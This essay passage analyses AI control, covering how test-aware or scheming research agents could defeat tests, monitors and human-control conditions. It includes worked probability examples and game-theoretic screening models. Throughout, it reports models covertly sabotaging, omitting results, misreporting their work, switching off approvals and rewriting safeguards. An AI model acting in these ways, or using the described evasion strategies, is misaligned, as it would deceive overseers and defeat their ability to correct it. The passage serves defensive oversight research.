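Agents also produce a lot of poor research without misleading anyone. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes an experiment in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on the questions behind two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions, and the original authors rejected both resulting papers. The agents had misjudged what counts as publishable, failed to back out of dead ends and drifted from their instructions. A second model made the same kinds of mistakes.

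So an overseer who finds a flaw in an agent's research today should usually suspect bad work or a habit of exaggeration before sabotage. The overseer still has to consider sabotage, because checking removes it at a different rate from the other flaws.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of an agent's reports contain an ordinary flaw and 0.1% contain sabotage. Sabotage then accounts for about 0.5% of the bad reports. Now suppose the overseer's checks catch 90% of the ordinary flaws but only 10% of the sabotage, because the saboteur chose something that was hard to find. Among the bad reports that get through, the share with sabotage is

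(0.001 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.001 × 0.9) ≈ 4.3%.

Ordinary flaws are still far more common than sabotage, but sabotage's share of the remaining flaws is now almost nine times as large. Sabotage could do more damage than its share suggests if it is also aimed at the most important findings. If agents became better researchers, they would make fewer honest mistakes that could mask sabotage, and its share would rise further.

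### Why METR thought the risk was low

Anthropic argues in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) that its Claude models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The company says they probably don't have strong abilities to act covertly, and considers it very unlikely that they have a severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects all their behaviour.

Anthropic thinks its precautions would probably prevent a catastrophe from "diffuse sandbagging", but its argument for this takes up less than a page. Researchers use "diffuse" for harm that builds up over many small failures, none of which matters much alone. The same part of Anthropic's report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, and Claude has an obvious conflict of interest.

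METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, gave a second opinion in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to block publication or remove passages, but removed nothing.

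Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Some examples left out of the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

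If the models are safe mainly because they aren't capable enough to do serious harm, someone has to check again whenever they improve. In November, METR reviewed a different part of the report, this time with much more access to Anthropic's data. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

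## What does a clean test record show about a system that may know it is being tested?

People find out whether a machine is predictable and reliable largely by trying it out. They judge predictability by varying the conditions and seeing whether it responds as they expect, and reliability by counting its failures. In both cases they assume that it will behave in use as it did in the trials. If a system can recognise a trial, this assumption may fail, and a clean record may then be very weak evidence of how it will behave in use.

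### What 300 clean trials establish

A machine that fails at random on 1% of jobs has about a 5% chance of completing 300 independent trials without a failure. A model that sabotages 1% of tasks would have a similar chance of completing UK AISI's 297 scenarios without sabotage. Testers who see 300 clean trials can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. After *n* clean trials, that limit is about 3/*n*, so lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean trials.

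This limit applies to the failure rate in the trials. It applies to real use only if the trials resemble real use. Suppose testers try out a delivery robot 300 times in dry weather, but one in ten of its real deliveries is in the rain. If it fails whenever it rains, all 300 trials could still be clean. The failure rate in use could then be as high as

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100% ≈ 11%,

and more dry trials wouldn't reveal the problem.

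The testers can solve this by hosing down the course, because water affects the robot's wheels the same way wherever it comes from. But if a system behaves differently when it believes it is being tested, the testers have to change what it believes. UK AISI's scenarios support a 1% limit only if models behave the same way in real work as in the scenarios.

### Three kinds of bad system with the same record

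Suppose an overseer starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that a system is bad, and the system then passes 100 tests without misbehaving. Let *c* be the chance that a bad system would pass all 100. If a good system always passes, Bayes' rule gives

P(bad, given a clean record) = 0.1*c* / (0.1*c* + 0.9).

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 systems, 900 are good and 100 are bad. All the good ones pass the test. How many bad ones pass depends on what is wrong with them.

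| What "bad" means | Chance of passing 100 tests (*c*) | Bad systems that pass | Chance that a system that passed is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary fault that shows in 5% of trials | 0.95<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.006 | 0.6 of 100 | 0.6/900.6 ≈ 0.07% |
| A schemer that misbehaves only in the 1% of tests it fails to recognise | 0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.37 | 36.6 of 100 | 36.6/936.6 ≈ 3.9% |
| A schemer that recognises every test | 1 | 100 of 100 | 100/1,000 = 10% |

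The overseer would need about 510 clean tests to lower the chance for the second kind of system to 0.07%. If the schemer recognised all but one test in 1,000, the overseer would need about 5,100. If it recognised every test, the chance would stay at 10% however many tests the overseer ran.

Even these figures depend on each test being an independent chance to catch the schemer. If the overseer wrote all 510 tests from one template, a schemer that recognised the first would probably recognise the rest.

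In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) criticise a similar calculation. In their example, a company gives its coding assistant even odds of being misaligned, and assumes that a misaligned assistant would write insecure code on 1% of tasks. After 1,000 clean tests, the odds that it is misaligned fall below 1 in 20,000. Kovařík and colleagues call this argument naive, because assuming a fixed rate of 1% means assuming that the AI isn't strategic. If a misaligned assistant would write insecure code only after its release, the odds would still be even after the tests.

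A system can behave differently in tests without planning to. Kovařík and colleagues also describe an experiment on digital organisms, programs that copy themselves and evolve. The experimenters wanted to avoid organisms that copied quickly, so they checked the copying rate in certain test episodes. The organisms evolved to copy quickly in every episode except those.

### How well models recognise tests

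Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell when it is being tested rather than used for real, or its belief that it is being tested. Researchers measure it by checking whether a model's output mentions the possibility unprompted and by asking the model directly.

Souly and colleagues had an AI model search their transcripts for any mention of a test, and people reviewed what it flagged. The pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned a possible test in 12.7% of cases when it didn't reason in writing first and 17.1% when it did. The figures for Sonnet 4.5 were 26.5% and 36.3%. A model that mentions a test may not believe it is in one, and the models often went on to work as though the job were real. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the researchers couldn't read its reasoning.

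They also showed models pairs of transcripts and asked which was more likely to come from a test. To find out what gave the tests away, they took coding jobs that the Institute's staff had given to Claude and ran them again in the simulated company. The best model identified the simulated version only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Models did much better on the sabotage scenarios, often because they noticed that the work was unusually sensitive. So the simulated company was fairly convincing, but the sabotage jobs looked suspicious.

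Souly and colleagues point out that suspicion may undermine a test less when sensitive jobs trigger it. A model that suspects a test whenever it gets a sensitive job will also suspect one when the job is real, so its behaviour in the test may still be a fair guide. This holds only if companies actually give models such jobs, and in the same proportions as the test does.

In UK AISI's second study, the pre-release version of Opus 4.7 raised the possibility of a test noticeably more often than the other models did. It was also the only one that never continued another model's sabotage. It may be better behaved, or it may have behaved well because it suspected a test. UK AISI also found that the models mostly couldn't tell that they hadn't written the earlier work themselves, so noticing this probably doesn't explain the good result.

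In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to classify 746 transcripts as tests or real use. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real session. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. Within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model tested scored highest.

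Some of what the models picked up on had nothing to do with testing. All of them rated real sessions as more lifelike when a Claude model had produced them, and which model produced a session accounted for about 11% of the variation in ratings. Li and colleagues developed a partial correction for this. Their study measured what models can do when asked, which doesn't show how often models think about tests while working.

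As more models learn to spot tests, Bengio and colleagues warn, dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

Some evaluators have started to discount their own results. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often. Apollo Research said that GPT-6 Astra's low rates of misbehaviour proved little, partly because of such awareness. According to OpenAI, Astra mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting.

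If a model reasons during a test about how it will be graded, OpenAI suggests treating that test much like one the model saw during training. The model may well have the quality being tested, but a good score no longer shows that it does.

### What models do when they suspect a test

A model that recognises a test won't necessarily behave better in it. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety tests with similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Models did substantially better when told what the test was for, and substantially worse when given a false purpose.

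A single sentence can change a model's answers if it reveals the purpose of the questions. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026), researchers announced an alignment test before asking 20 models about going to war, and all 20 became less willing to start one. This response doesn't require a hidden aim, just as a driver doesn't need one to slow down on seeing a police car.

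Some newer models may respond more strongly to signs that they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment on one task that tempted models to cheat. Adding a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced cheating by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% of runs to 7%. The same line reduced the earlier Fable 5.1's cheating only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

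Developers don't always measure this effect. When Anthropic's researchers examined the internal activity of a related model, Mythos 5.2, during automated audits, they found signs in 43% of transcripts that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the company gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, or even in which direction.

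A model's beliefs about its situation can bias test results in either direction. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may take risks that it wouldn't take in reality, much as people drive recklessly in video games, and its results then overstate the danger. The results understate the danger if the model behaves better than usual, as it may when it thinks someone is testing its alignment. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), a study of a security incident at UK AISI, therefore treats these as separate problems.

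### Why awareness isn't evidence of sabotage

In the worked example, a schemer that recognised every test left the overseer's estimated probability of scheming at 10%, where it started. Test awareness can make a clean record uninformative, but the record can't raise that probability as long as honest systems pass the tests at least as reliably as schemers do.

We should also expect any capable model, honest or not, to recognise a test. Most students know when they are sitting an exam, and this doesn't make them cheats. *Position* (Duan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) calls evaluation awareness a precondition for gaming a test, but a model that has it may still have no intention of gaming one.

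An overseer who learns that a model recognised its tests should move back towards what they believed before the tests. Any good reasons they already had to trust the model still apply, but an overseer who relied on the tests alone now has very little reason to trust it.

### Making tests look like real use

Tests should become informative again if the system can't tell them from real use. Developers have tried to build such tests from real sessions. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes a method that replays an agent's real work and adds a test at the end. Another method takes real conversations, with identifying details removed, and has the new model write the next reply. With this second method, models suspect a test about as often as they do in ordinary use.

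OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 employee jobs used a similar approach. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of these jobs and Sol's did in 2.8%. The rate was 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from several models. When OpenAI left out every job in which either model showed awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Awareness stated in Astra's reasoning therefore doesn't explain its better record, though unstated awareness still could.

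Imperfectly disguised tests can catch a schemer that misbehaves whenever it fails to recognise one. If it had even a 10% chance of failing to recognise each test, it would pass 100 tests only about once in 38,000 attempts. A more cautious schemer could behave well whenever it had the slightest doubt, but it would then also behave well on many real jobs and miss chances to pursue its aim.

### A schemer that can't tell the difference

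*Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) analyses this dilemma mathematically. In its model, an overseer can give an agent *N* tests and release it only if it behaves well in all of them. After its release, the agent does the same task once more, for real.

A misaligned agent gains *R* if it misbehaves on the real task and loses 1 if it behaves well. Its payoff is 0 if the overseer never releases it, and it cares about the tests only as a way to be released. This is meant to be a very bad case, because the agent would rather stay unused than do the real task properly.

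If the agent knows which tasks are tests, it passes them all and then misbehaves. So the overseer makes every task look the same and wipes the agent's memory after each one, or runs many identical copies. This is the "imperfect recall" of the title. The agent may understand the whole arrangement, but it doesn't know where it is in the sequence, so it can't plan to behave well now and badly later. It can only choose a probability *p* of behaving well, which is the same every time. The arrangement is then worth

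*p*<sup>*N*</sup> × [(1 − *p*)*R* − *p*]

to the agent. The first part is its chance of passing every test, and the part in brackets is what it can expect from the real task. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the agent does best with

*p* = *N*/(*N* + 1) × *R*/(*R* + 1).

Suppose *R* is 9. The agent never behaves well more than 90% of the time, because it would then expect to lose by being released. With ten tests, its best choice is to behave well about 82% of the time, and it passes all ten about 13% of the time. With 100 tests, its best choice is to behave well about 89% of the time, and it passes all 100 about once in 100,000 attempts. An overseer who initially saw a 10% chance that the agent was bad would lower that estimate to about one in a million after 100 clean tests.

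The result is weaker against an agent with more to gain. If *R* is 99, the agent passes 100 tests about 14% of the time, and after a clean record the overseer assigns a probability of about 1.5% to the agent being an adversary. But this agent also behaves well on the real task 98% of the time, because an agent that can't tell tests from real use has to behave well in both to avoid the risk of exposure.

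Chen and colleagues prove that more tests always make a misaligned agent less likely to pass, and that enough tests let the overseer screen out almost all such agents. This holds even if the overseer can't commit to a release rule in advance.

The guarantee also holds if the agent gets some clues about whether it is in a test or in real use, provided that every possible clue appears in the tests with at least some minimum probability. Some tests can therefore be obvious fakes. The guarantee fails if some clue appears only in real use. For example, if real jobs included payments that the agent could confirm with a bank, and the testers could not imitate this, a schemer could wait for a confirmed payment before misbehaving.

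Without the memory wipe, an overseer could choose the number of tests at random, so that the agent never knows whether the next task is real. This works only if the overseer commits to releasing the agent after that number of tests, even when a misaligned agent would certainly misbehave then. An overseer who couldn't make that commitment would do no better than with no tests.

### What the model needs

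Chen and colleagues list three conditions a task must meet: the overseer can simulate it convincingly, the agent cares about the outcome only when the task is real, and the overseer can judge the agent's behaviour in the test. They suspect that the most valuable tasks may be the hardest to simulate and judge.

Short coding jobs probably come close to meeting these conditions. An overseer can copy them from past work, plant a known opportunity to cheat, and start a fresh copy of the agent each time. A research programme that lasts for months is much harder to simulate, and the agent needs its notes to do the work. The results are also hard to judge, since human auditors with full records couldn't reliably tell sabotaged studies from honest ones.

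The agent in the model also gets only one real task, which is the same as the tests. A real agent might do thousands of jobs and save its misbehaviour for one that matters far more than any test it could have seen. If nothing in the tests resembles that job, the job itself is a clue that the agent is not being tested.

### Realism for whom?

The UN drafts also call for realistic weapons tests, but the aim is to make the trials match battlefield conditions. This is the same kind of problem as the delivery robot's with rain, where the conditions of use differ from those of the test.

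Engineers often replace a test missile's warhead with radio equipment that sends back data. The test is still realistic as long as the change doesn't affect how the missile flies or finds its target. But the missing warhead would be an excellent clue to a strategic system that it was being tested. Testers could therefore fully meet the requirement for realism while making it obvious to such a system, every time, that nothing was at stake.

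## Which other control conditions fail, and which survive?

A system that recognises tests can look predictable and reliable without being either. Not all the other conditions of human control depend on tests. Some inform the person in charge or hold someone accountable for the outcome, and others limit what the system can do.

Suppose a company wants to know whether a new training method makes its models safer. An AI research agent trains two copies of a small model, one with the usual method and one with the new method, and asks each the same 1,000 questions. It reports that the first copy gave 80 deceptive answers and the second gave 20, and it recommends the new method for the company's next large model. The overseer has to decide whether to adopt the method.

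The agent might be right, or it might have made an honest mistake. But suppose it is scheming. It also tried a second set of questions that looked less like a test, found that the new method made no difference there, and left that result out. A schemer might like such a method because it would make later models seem safer than they are.

### Transparency

People can find out why a transparent weapon did what it did. If a drone attacks a tractor, its records might show that the heat of the tractor's engine matched the profile of an armoured vehicle. The diplomats in Geneva softened the transparency condition near the end of their talks. The December draft asked states to ensure that people understood a weapon's capabilities and effects. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained on 3 September that understanding is difficult to ensure, so the new wording required only that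 people can understand them.

Either version is useful for the drone, which has no reason to falsify its heat records. If the research overseer asks the agent why it chose those 1,000 questions, the agent might answer that they are the standard set. That answer could be true and still leave the overseer unaware of the second set.

A reader can detect deception in the agent's chain of thought only to the extent that it is faithful, meaning that it accurately reflects what produced the output. This is true even though the agent writes it to work through the task and not to answer the overseer. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems while they run, concludes that current evidence doesn't establish this faithfulness. The survey distinguishes faithfulness from access to the reasoning, and some overseers don't have full access. OpenAI shows customers only summaries of its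 models' reasoning, while Anthropic offers the raw text in one display mode.

Even faithful reasoning may not help a monitor, and a monitor may succeed without anyone knowing how the model reached its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a gap of this kind in each of two case studies, using three open-weight models. In the first, the models reasoned about security flaws in software. Information inside the models influenced their behaviour, but a monitor that had the correct answers did no better than always guessing the most common outcome. In the second, a hint from an authority sometimes changed a model's answer. A monitor could detect when this had happened, although seven kinds of analysis failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind it.

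*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) also notes that models often rely on a leaked answer or a user's stated belief without mentioning it in their reasoning. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes a benchmark on which monitors did worse when a cue mainly affected the final answer than when a further condition shaped the reasoning leading to it. Deciding not to mention a second set of questions takes hardly any reasoning, so that omission is probably one of the harder ones to catch.

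OpenAI measured how well its models can control their written reasoning by giving them rules for it, such as avoiding certain keywords or using only lowercase letters. When the reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens (fragments of words) long, GPT-6 Astra followed the rule 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5. In one case, OpenAI asked Astra which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told it to think about anything else. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug by the window, then answered correctly.

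Astra was following instructions there, but its reasoning was also less informative when nobody asked it to hide anything, mostly because it wrote less. In a test of how patients' opinions affect answers to health questions, though, even its longer reasoning supported answers that the opinions had shifted by giving reasons that seemed independent of them. Oddly, Astra's final answers in that test acknowledged the influence more often than Sol's did.

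There are two reasons to keep monitoring written reasoning. First, models still seem to need it for difficult work, as Astra did for its secret maths problems, although *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a LessWrong commentary, calls OpenAI's claims about hidden reasoning unjustified. Second, developers may be able to train models to reveal more. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports a method that substantially restored the usefulness of reasoning in models that researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor, and improved it in ordinary models. The method targets reasoning that lacks the information a monitor needs, and may work less well on a model that has a reason to withhold it.

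For the overseer, this makes written reasoning better at exposing a bad report than at vouching for a good one. Suppose honest agents never write anything like "leave out the second set because it makes the method look bad", and schemers write it 30% of the time. Finding that sentence would settle the matter. If the overseer starts with a 10% suspicion of scheming, not finding it lowers the suspicion only to

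(0.1 × 0.7) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9) ≈ 7%.

### Accurate information

The December draft of the GGE on LAWS asked states to provide training and understandable interfaces to keep commanders accurately informed. These measures help a person read a display correctly, and they work if the display is accurate or its errors are accidental.

The research overseer may have a summary, some charts, a results file and the code that produced them, all written by the agent. If all four agree, that rules out some careless mistakes, but it is much weaker evidence against deception, because a deceptive agent could make them agree.

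OpenAI tested how often its models misreport their own work, using programming tasks chosen to elicit false reports. It counted false claims that a model had completed an action, had access to a tool, or had verified something. Sol made such claims four times as often as Astra. In a simpler test, a task called for a web search but the search tool was unavailable, and Sol failed to disclose this ten times as often as Astra. Astra's lower rates are a useful improvement, since an overseer might well rely on a claim like "I repeated the comparison with five new copies".

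These tests catch false statements that somebody can check against the facts, but the scheming agent in the example doesn't need to make any. The new method did reduce deceptive answers from 80 to 20 on the first set. To catch the agent, the overseer would have to notice that something was missing.

The overseer can still use information that the agent didn't write and can't edit. For instance, the company's computing records might show that the project used 450 chip-hours when the experiment in the report should have taken about 300. The overseer could then ask what the other 150 were for. This wouldn't reveal the result of the second set, and the agent might have an innocent explanation, such as a crash, but it would have to explain a specific discrepancy. If the agent could also edit the records, the overseer would lose this check.

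### Timely intervention

Someone needs a reason to press a stop button, and with a weapon the reason is often visible. An operator watching a drone can see it turn towards a village, or keep circling after its target has gone, and call it back.

The chance of stopping something in time depends on two things:

P(stopped in time) = P(warning) × P(someone acts in time, given a warning).

Suppose people act in time on 95% of warnings. If ordinary faults trigger a warning 90% of the time, people will stop about 86% of them. If sabotage triggers a warning only 10% of the time, they will stop 9.5% of it. Even a perfect stop button and faster staff would raise this only to 10%, because the other 90% of sabotage triggers no warning.

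A strategic agent can influence how often warnings appear. OpenAI monitors all work in which Astra uses tools, and inside the company the monitoring system pages people who can stop the work. The system ranks the problems it finds and pages the security team about any in the top category. When OpenAI told Astra to covertly sabotage the company's systems in a simulation, Astra sometimes kept the sabotage out of the top category. A monitor designed for that test, which saw both Astra's reasoning and its actions, missed almost nothing.

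Monitors can give good warning of some sabotage, at least when it involves conspicuous actions such as switching off the monitoring. Leaving out a set of questions is much less conspicuous. An overseer watching the agent live would see it finish an experiment, start a report and hand it in on time.

The overseer has more time than a drone operator, because the company might not start training its large model for another month and could stop halfway through. But waiting doesn't help unless someone learns something new in the meantime.

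### Accountability

Under the December draft of the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". States must make individuals accountable through a responsible human chain of command and have ways to investigate possible violations of the laws of war.

These rules never depended on the weapon caring about punishment. A scheming agent has no rank, salary or freedom to lose, but it might care whether its developers retrain or withdraw it. That would give it a reason both to behave well and to hide any misbehavior.

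Accountability therefore has to work through people, and it is unclear what the overseer could have known. Suppose the company adopts the new training method and its next model deceives customers. By Miller's standard, the overseer is responsible for taking a known risk, but they may have had no practical way to know about the second set of questions.

Banks face a similar problem when a manager approves a loan based on forged payslips. A bank wouldn't usually blame the manager for missing an excellent forgery, but it would if its rules required a call to the employer and the manager didn't make one. A company could write similar rules for AI research, but it would first have to decide which check would be equivalent to calling the employer. Until it does, the overseer and the agent's developer can dispute whether the overseer should have checked a report that looked sound.

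The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots thinks accountability depends on the other conditions. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), it told delegates that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control over the weapon. Miller thinks a known risk is enough. For the training method, both views seem partly right. The company can fairly hold the overseer responsible for adopting the method without a check, but blaming the overseer for not knowing about a well-hidden result would be much harder to justify.

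Investigators would also struggle, because they would arrive months later and work largely from the agent's records. Even if they found the second set of questions, they might not be able to tell whether the agent had hidden it or thought it unimportant.

### Caps on time, area and number

Each condition so far has relied on someone knowing enough. The December draft of the GGE on LAWS also listed limits on the types of target, the duration, the geographical area and the number of engagements a weapon can carry out by itself. The ICRC urged states to keep the detail of the corresponding measures in the July version.

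These restrictions can partly make up for a lack of knowledge. Miller argues that some unpredictability may be acceptable if a weapon carries a small charge, flies only a few kilometres and operates where civilians left long ago. None of these conditions depends on honest reports from the weapon. For example, a drone with a 20-minute battery can't fly for an hour, whatever its software does.

A company can set similar caps for a research agent. Duration becomes an expiry date, and area becomes the machines and data the agent can reach. The number of engagements could become the number of experiments. In the example, the agent might get two weeks, 500 chip-hours, a closed network and permission for three comparisons.

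A cap on comparisons also limits one way of steering conclusions. An agent that ran 20 independent tests of a useless method had a 64% chance of at least one significant result. With three tests, the chance is

1 − 0.95<sup>3</sup> ≈ 14%.

The agent could still pick three comparisons that it predicts will favour the method. A tight cap also helps an agent trying to make a good method fail, because the agent can blame the failure on the shortage of computing time.

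Caps work without the agent's cooperation only if something else enforces them. OpenAI tested how its models respond to barriers such as access-denied messages, mostly in low-stakes office tasks. Sol looked for another way to do the forbidden action in 64% of runs, and Astra did so in 19%. A closed network is a much better barrier than a message, but it isn't perfect either. OpenAI says that Astra, with suitable tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them.

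### Human approval of changes

Under the December draft, a weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention. By 3 September, the chair had adopted the word "material" throughout the text because terms such as "substantially" were ambiguous, according to a United Nations transcript. Somebody still has to decide which changes are material, but engineers can settle many of these questions before a weapon leaves the factory, for example by locking its target list.

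Research plans change frequently, often for good reasons. Suppose the agent wants to replace 100 of its questions because they are badly worded. If the agent decides whether the change is worth mentioning, the condition depends almost entirely on its honesty. The company could instead lock the file of questions until a person signs off on the change. The lock would work whether or not the agent was honest, but the person would still rely partly on the agent's explanation when deciding.

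OpenAI has some evidence on how agents treat approval. In one test, a second model refused the agent permission to run a risky command. Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, usually by retrying something very similar, and Astra never did. But Astra did worse in the simulation of employees' jobs. One employee asked for an hourly helper to deal with failing software checks. Without asking, Astra gave the helper broader permissions than it needed and switched off approval for its individual actions. In another job, Astra rewrote a safeguard that blocked the change it was trying to deploy.

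The UK AI Security Institute saw something similar in its simulated hacking exercises. Astra often asked the user for permission (81%), but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%). In some of these cases, its reasoning showed that it knew the messages were automated.

None of this requires a secret aim, but an agent that had one could use the same openings. So approval still works as a barrier if the agent can't switch it off or approve its own requests, but it is much less useful for judging whether a change is a good idea.

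### Deactivation

The GGE on LAWS draft accepted either a way to deactivate the weapon in time or a mechanism by which it destroys, deactivates or neutralises itself. These serve much the same purpose for an ordinary weapon, but they are very different for an AI that may be scheming, because an operator needs a warning before pressing a button, while a self-deactivation timer works without one.

The company in the example could end the agent's access after two weeks, however well the work was going. When OpenAI introduced stricter safeguards for Astra inside the company, it similarly paused work that didn't meet them until people had fixed it, without needing evidence that the model involved had misbehaved. A time limit survives scheming better than any other condition here, as long as the agent can't tamper with the timer. The agent could still persuade the overseer to grant another two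 weeks, so an extension again depends on the agent's candour.

### After the agent has stopped

Limiting a weapon usually limits the harm it can do. The December draft prohibited using an autonomous weapon if people couldn't anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires.

Limiting a research agent doesn't limit its findings in the same way. Suppose the agent stays within its limits of two weeks, 500 chip-hours and a closed network, and the company then switches it off. The overseer believes the agent's report. The company uses the new method on a model that needs millions of chip-hours to train and that millions of people will use. It also publishes the method, and two competitors copy it. The agent never exceeded its limits, and people with full authority took every later step. Deleting the agent would not affect any of these uses of the method.

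Some weapons, such as landmines, can also kill people decades after a battle, which is why the CCW has a protocol requiring certain mines to destroy or deactivate themselves. But people can clear a mine once they find it, and nobody makes copies of it in the meantime. As more people build on a false finding, it can become harder to remove, and also more convincing because each new user looks like a reason to trust it.

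The company could instead limit how it uses the finding, for example by first trying the method on a model that no customer will use. That would reduce the harm from a mistake. But someone has to run the trial and report the results, and if the same agent does both, the overseer again has to decide whether to trust its report.

### Do the conditions fail together?

The weapons rules were never meant to rely on one condition. Roff and Moyes proposed four elements, and the drafts list many measures. Flying is safe partly because pilots, instruments and air traffic controllers catch different mistakes. A schemer would have to get past all the conditions at once, so it would be unfair to reject each one just because a schemer might get past it.

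How far this helps depends on whether the conditions fail separately. Suppose an overseer has four checks: tests, the agent's reasoning, its results and a monitor that raises alarms. Each misses 20% of serious problems. If the misses are independent, all four miss the same problem only

0.2<sup>4</sup> = 0.16%

of the time. If all four rely on the same false account, the rate could stay at 20%. Real checks would presumably fall somewhere in between.

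Suppose the agent in the example doesn't mention the second set of questions in its reasoning or its results. The overseer then has no reason to stop the work, and later has a reasonable excuse for adopting the method. This one omission is a failure of both transparency and information, and it causes the failure of intervention and much of the failure of accountability.

Extra layers of monitoring can still help. In OpenAI's sabotage simulation, monitors that saw Astra's actions as well as its reasoning caught far more sabotage than those that saw only its reasoning, because Astra had to make both look innocent. But a second layer adds little against sandbagging, because the agent's actions can look like an honest mistake.

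Caps, timers and closed networks fail for different reasons than conditions that rely on the agent's reports. A convincing report doesn't open a hole in a closed network, so these restrictions complement the other conditions well. Over time, though, people tend to loosen restrictions on a system with a good record. If the overseer does this, a schemer could use honest-looking reports to earn more computing time, wider access and fewer approvals.

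| Condition | Dependence on the agent's candour | What remains if it may be scheming |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability and reliability | High if it can recognise tests | Evidence from tests it can't tell from real use |
| Transparency | High | Reasoning that reveals misconduct; clean reasoning is weak evidence |
| Accurate information | High when the agent writes the records | Records it didn't write and can't edit |
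| Timely intervention | High for the warning, low for the button | The power to stop, and warnings of conspicuous acts |
| Accountability | Indirect, through what people could have known | Responsibility for taking a known risk or skipping a check |
| Caps on time, access and experiments | Low if something else enforces them | Limits on the agent's actions, but not on the use of its findings |
| Approval of changes | Low for the lock, high for the judgment | A barrier the agent can't remove by itself |
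| Deactivation | Low for a timer, high for a decision to extend | A certain end to the agent's work, but not to its effects |

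## What could replace the assumption of a non-strategic system?

Most of the conditions that fail against a scheming agent do so because the overseer relies on the agent to be candid. Developers could try to build AI systems that have no reason to deceive anyone, which would make the assumption of a non-strategic system true again. Or overseers could drop the assumption and rely only on findings that would hold up even if a scheming agent had produced them.

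### A predictor with no stake in the answer

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. If someone asked whether a new training method makes models less deceptive, it might answer "35%" and list its reasons. Its developers would never reward it for what people did with the answer, so it should have no incentive to give a false one.

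Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) develop the design in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They describe two ways current models may acquire goals nobody specified. Models learn to imitate human writing, and may pick up human drives such as self-preservation as they do. Developers then reward the answers people like, which encourages models to influence people.

To deal with imitation, developers would relabel the training text as a record of who claimed what. If a café claims on its website that it serves the best coffee in town, the predictor would learn only that the café made this claim. It would estimate separately how likely the claim is to be true. Developers could label measurements, completed computations and proven statements as facts. The predictor would then treat a text by someone who is plotting as evidence about that person rather than as an example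 to imitate.

To deal with rewards, developers would train the predictor on a fixed set of data, and nothing that happened after it released a prediction could affect that training. Rewarding accuracy in real use wouldn't be safe, because some predictions make themselves true. In one of the group's examples, slightly simplified here, a counter starts at zero and moves up or down by one at each step. If the predictor forecasts any chance between 25% and 75% that the counter will go up, that becomes the true chance. A predictor with the goal of keeping the counter near 10 could forecast 75% whenever it was lower and 25% whenever it was higher, and every forecast would be accurate.

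Bengio and colleagues therefore require training to treat futures alike if they were equally likely beforehand. The counter was as likely to drift to −10 as to 10, so a predictor that meets this requirement can't steer it to 10 in particular. It could still steer the counter towards zero, because zero has no separate opposite. The group also admits the requirement is difficult to test from the outside.

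They then prove a limit on how likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*.

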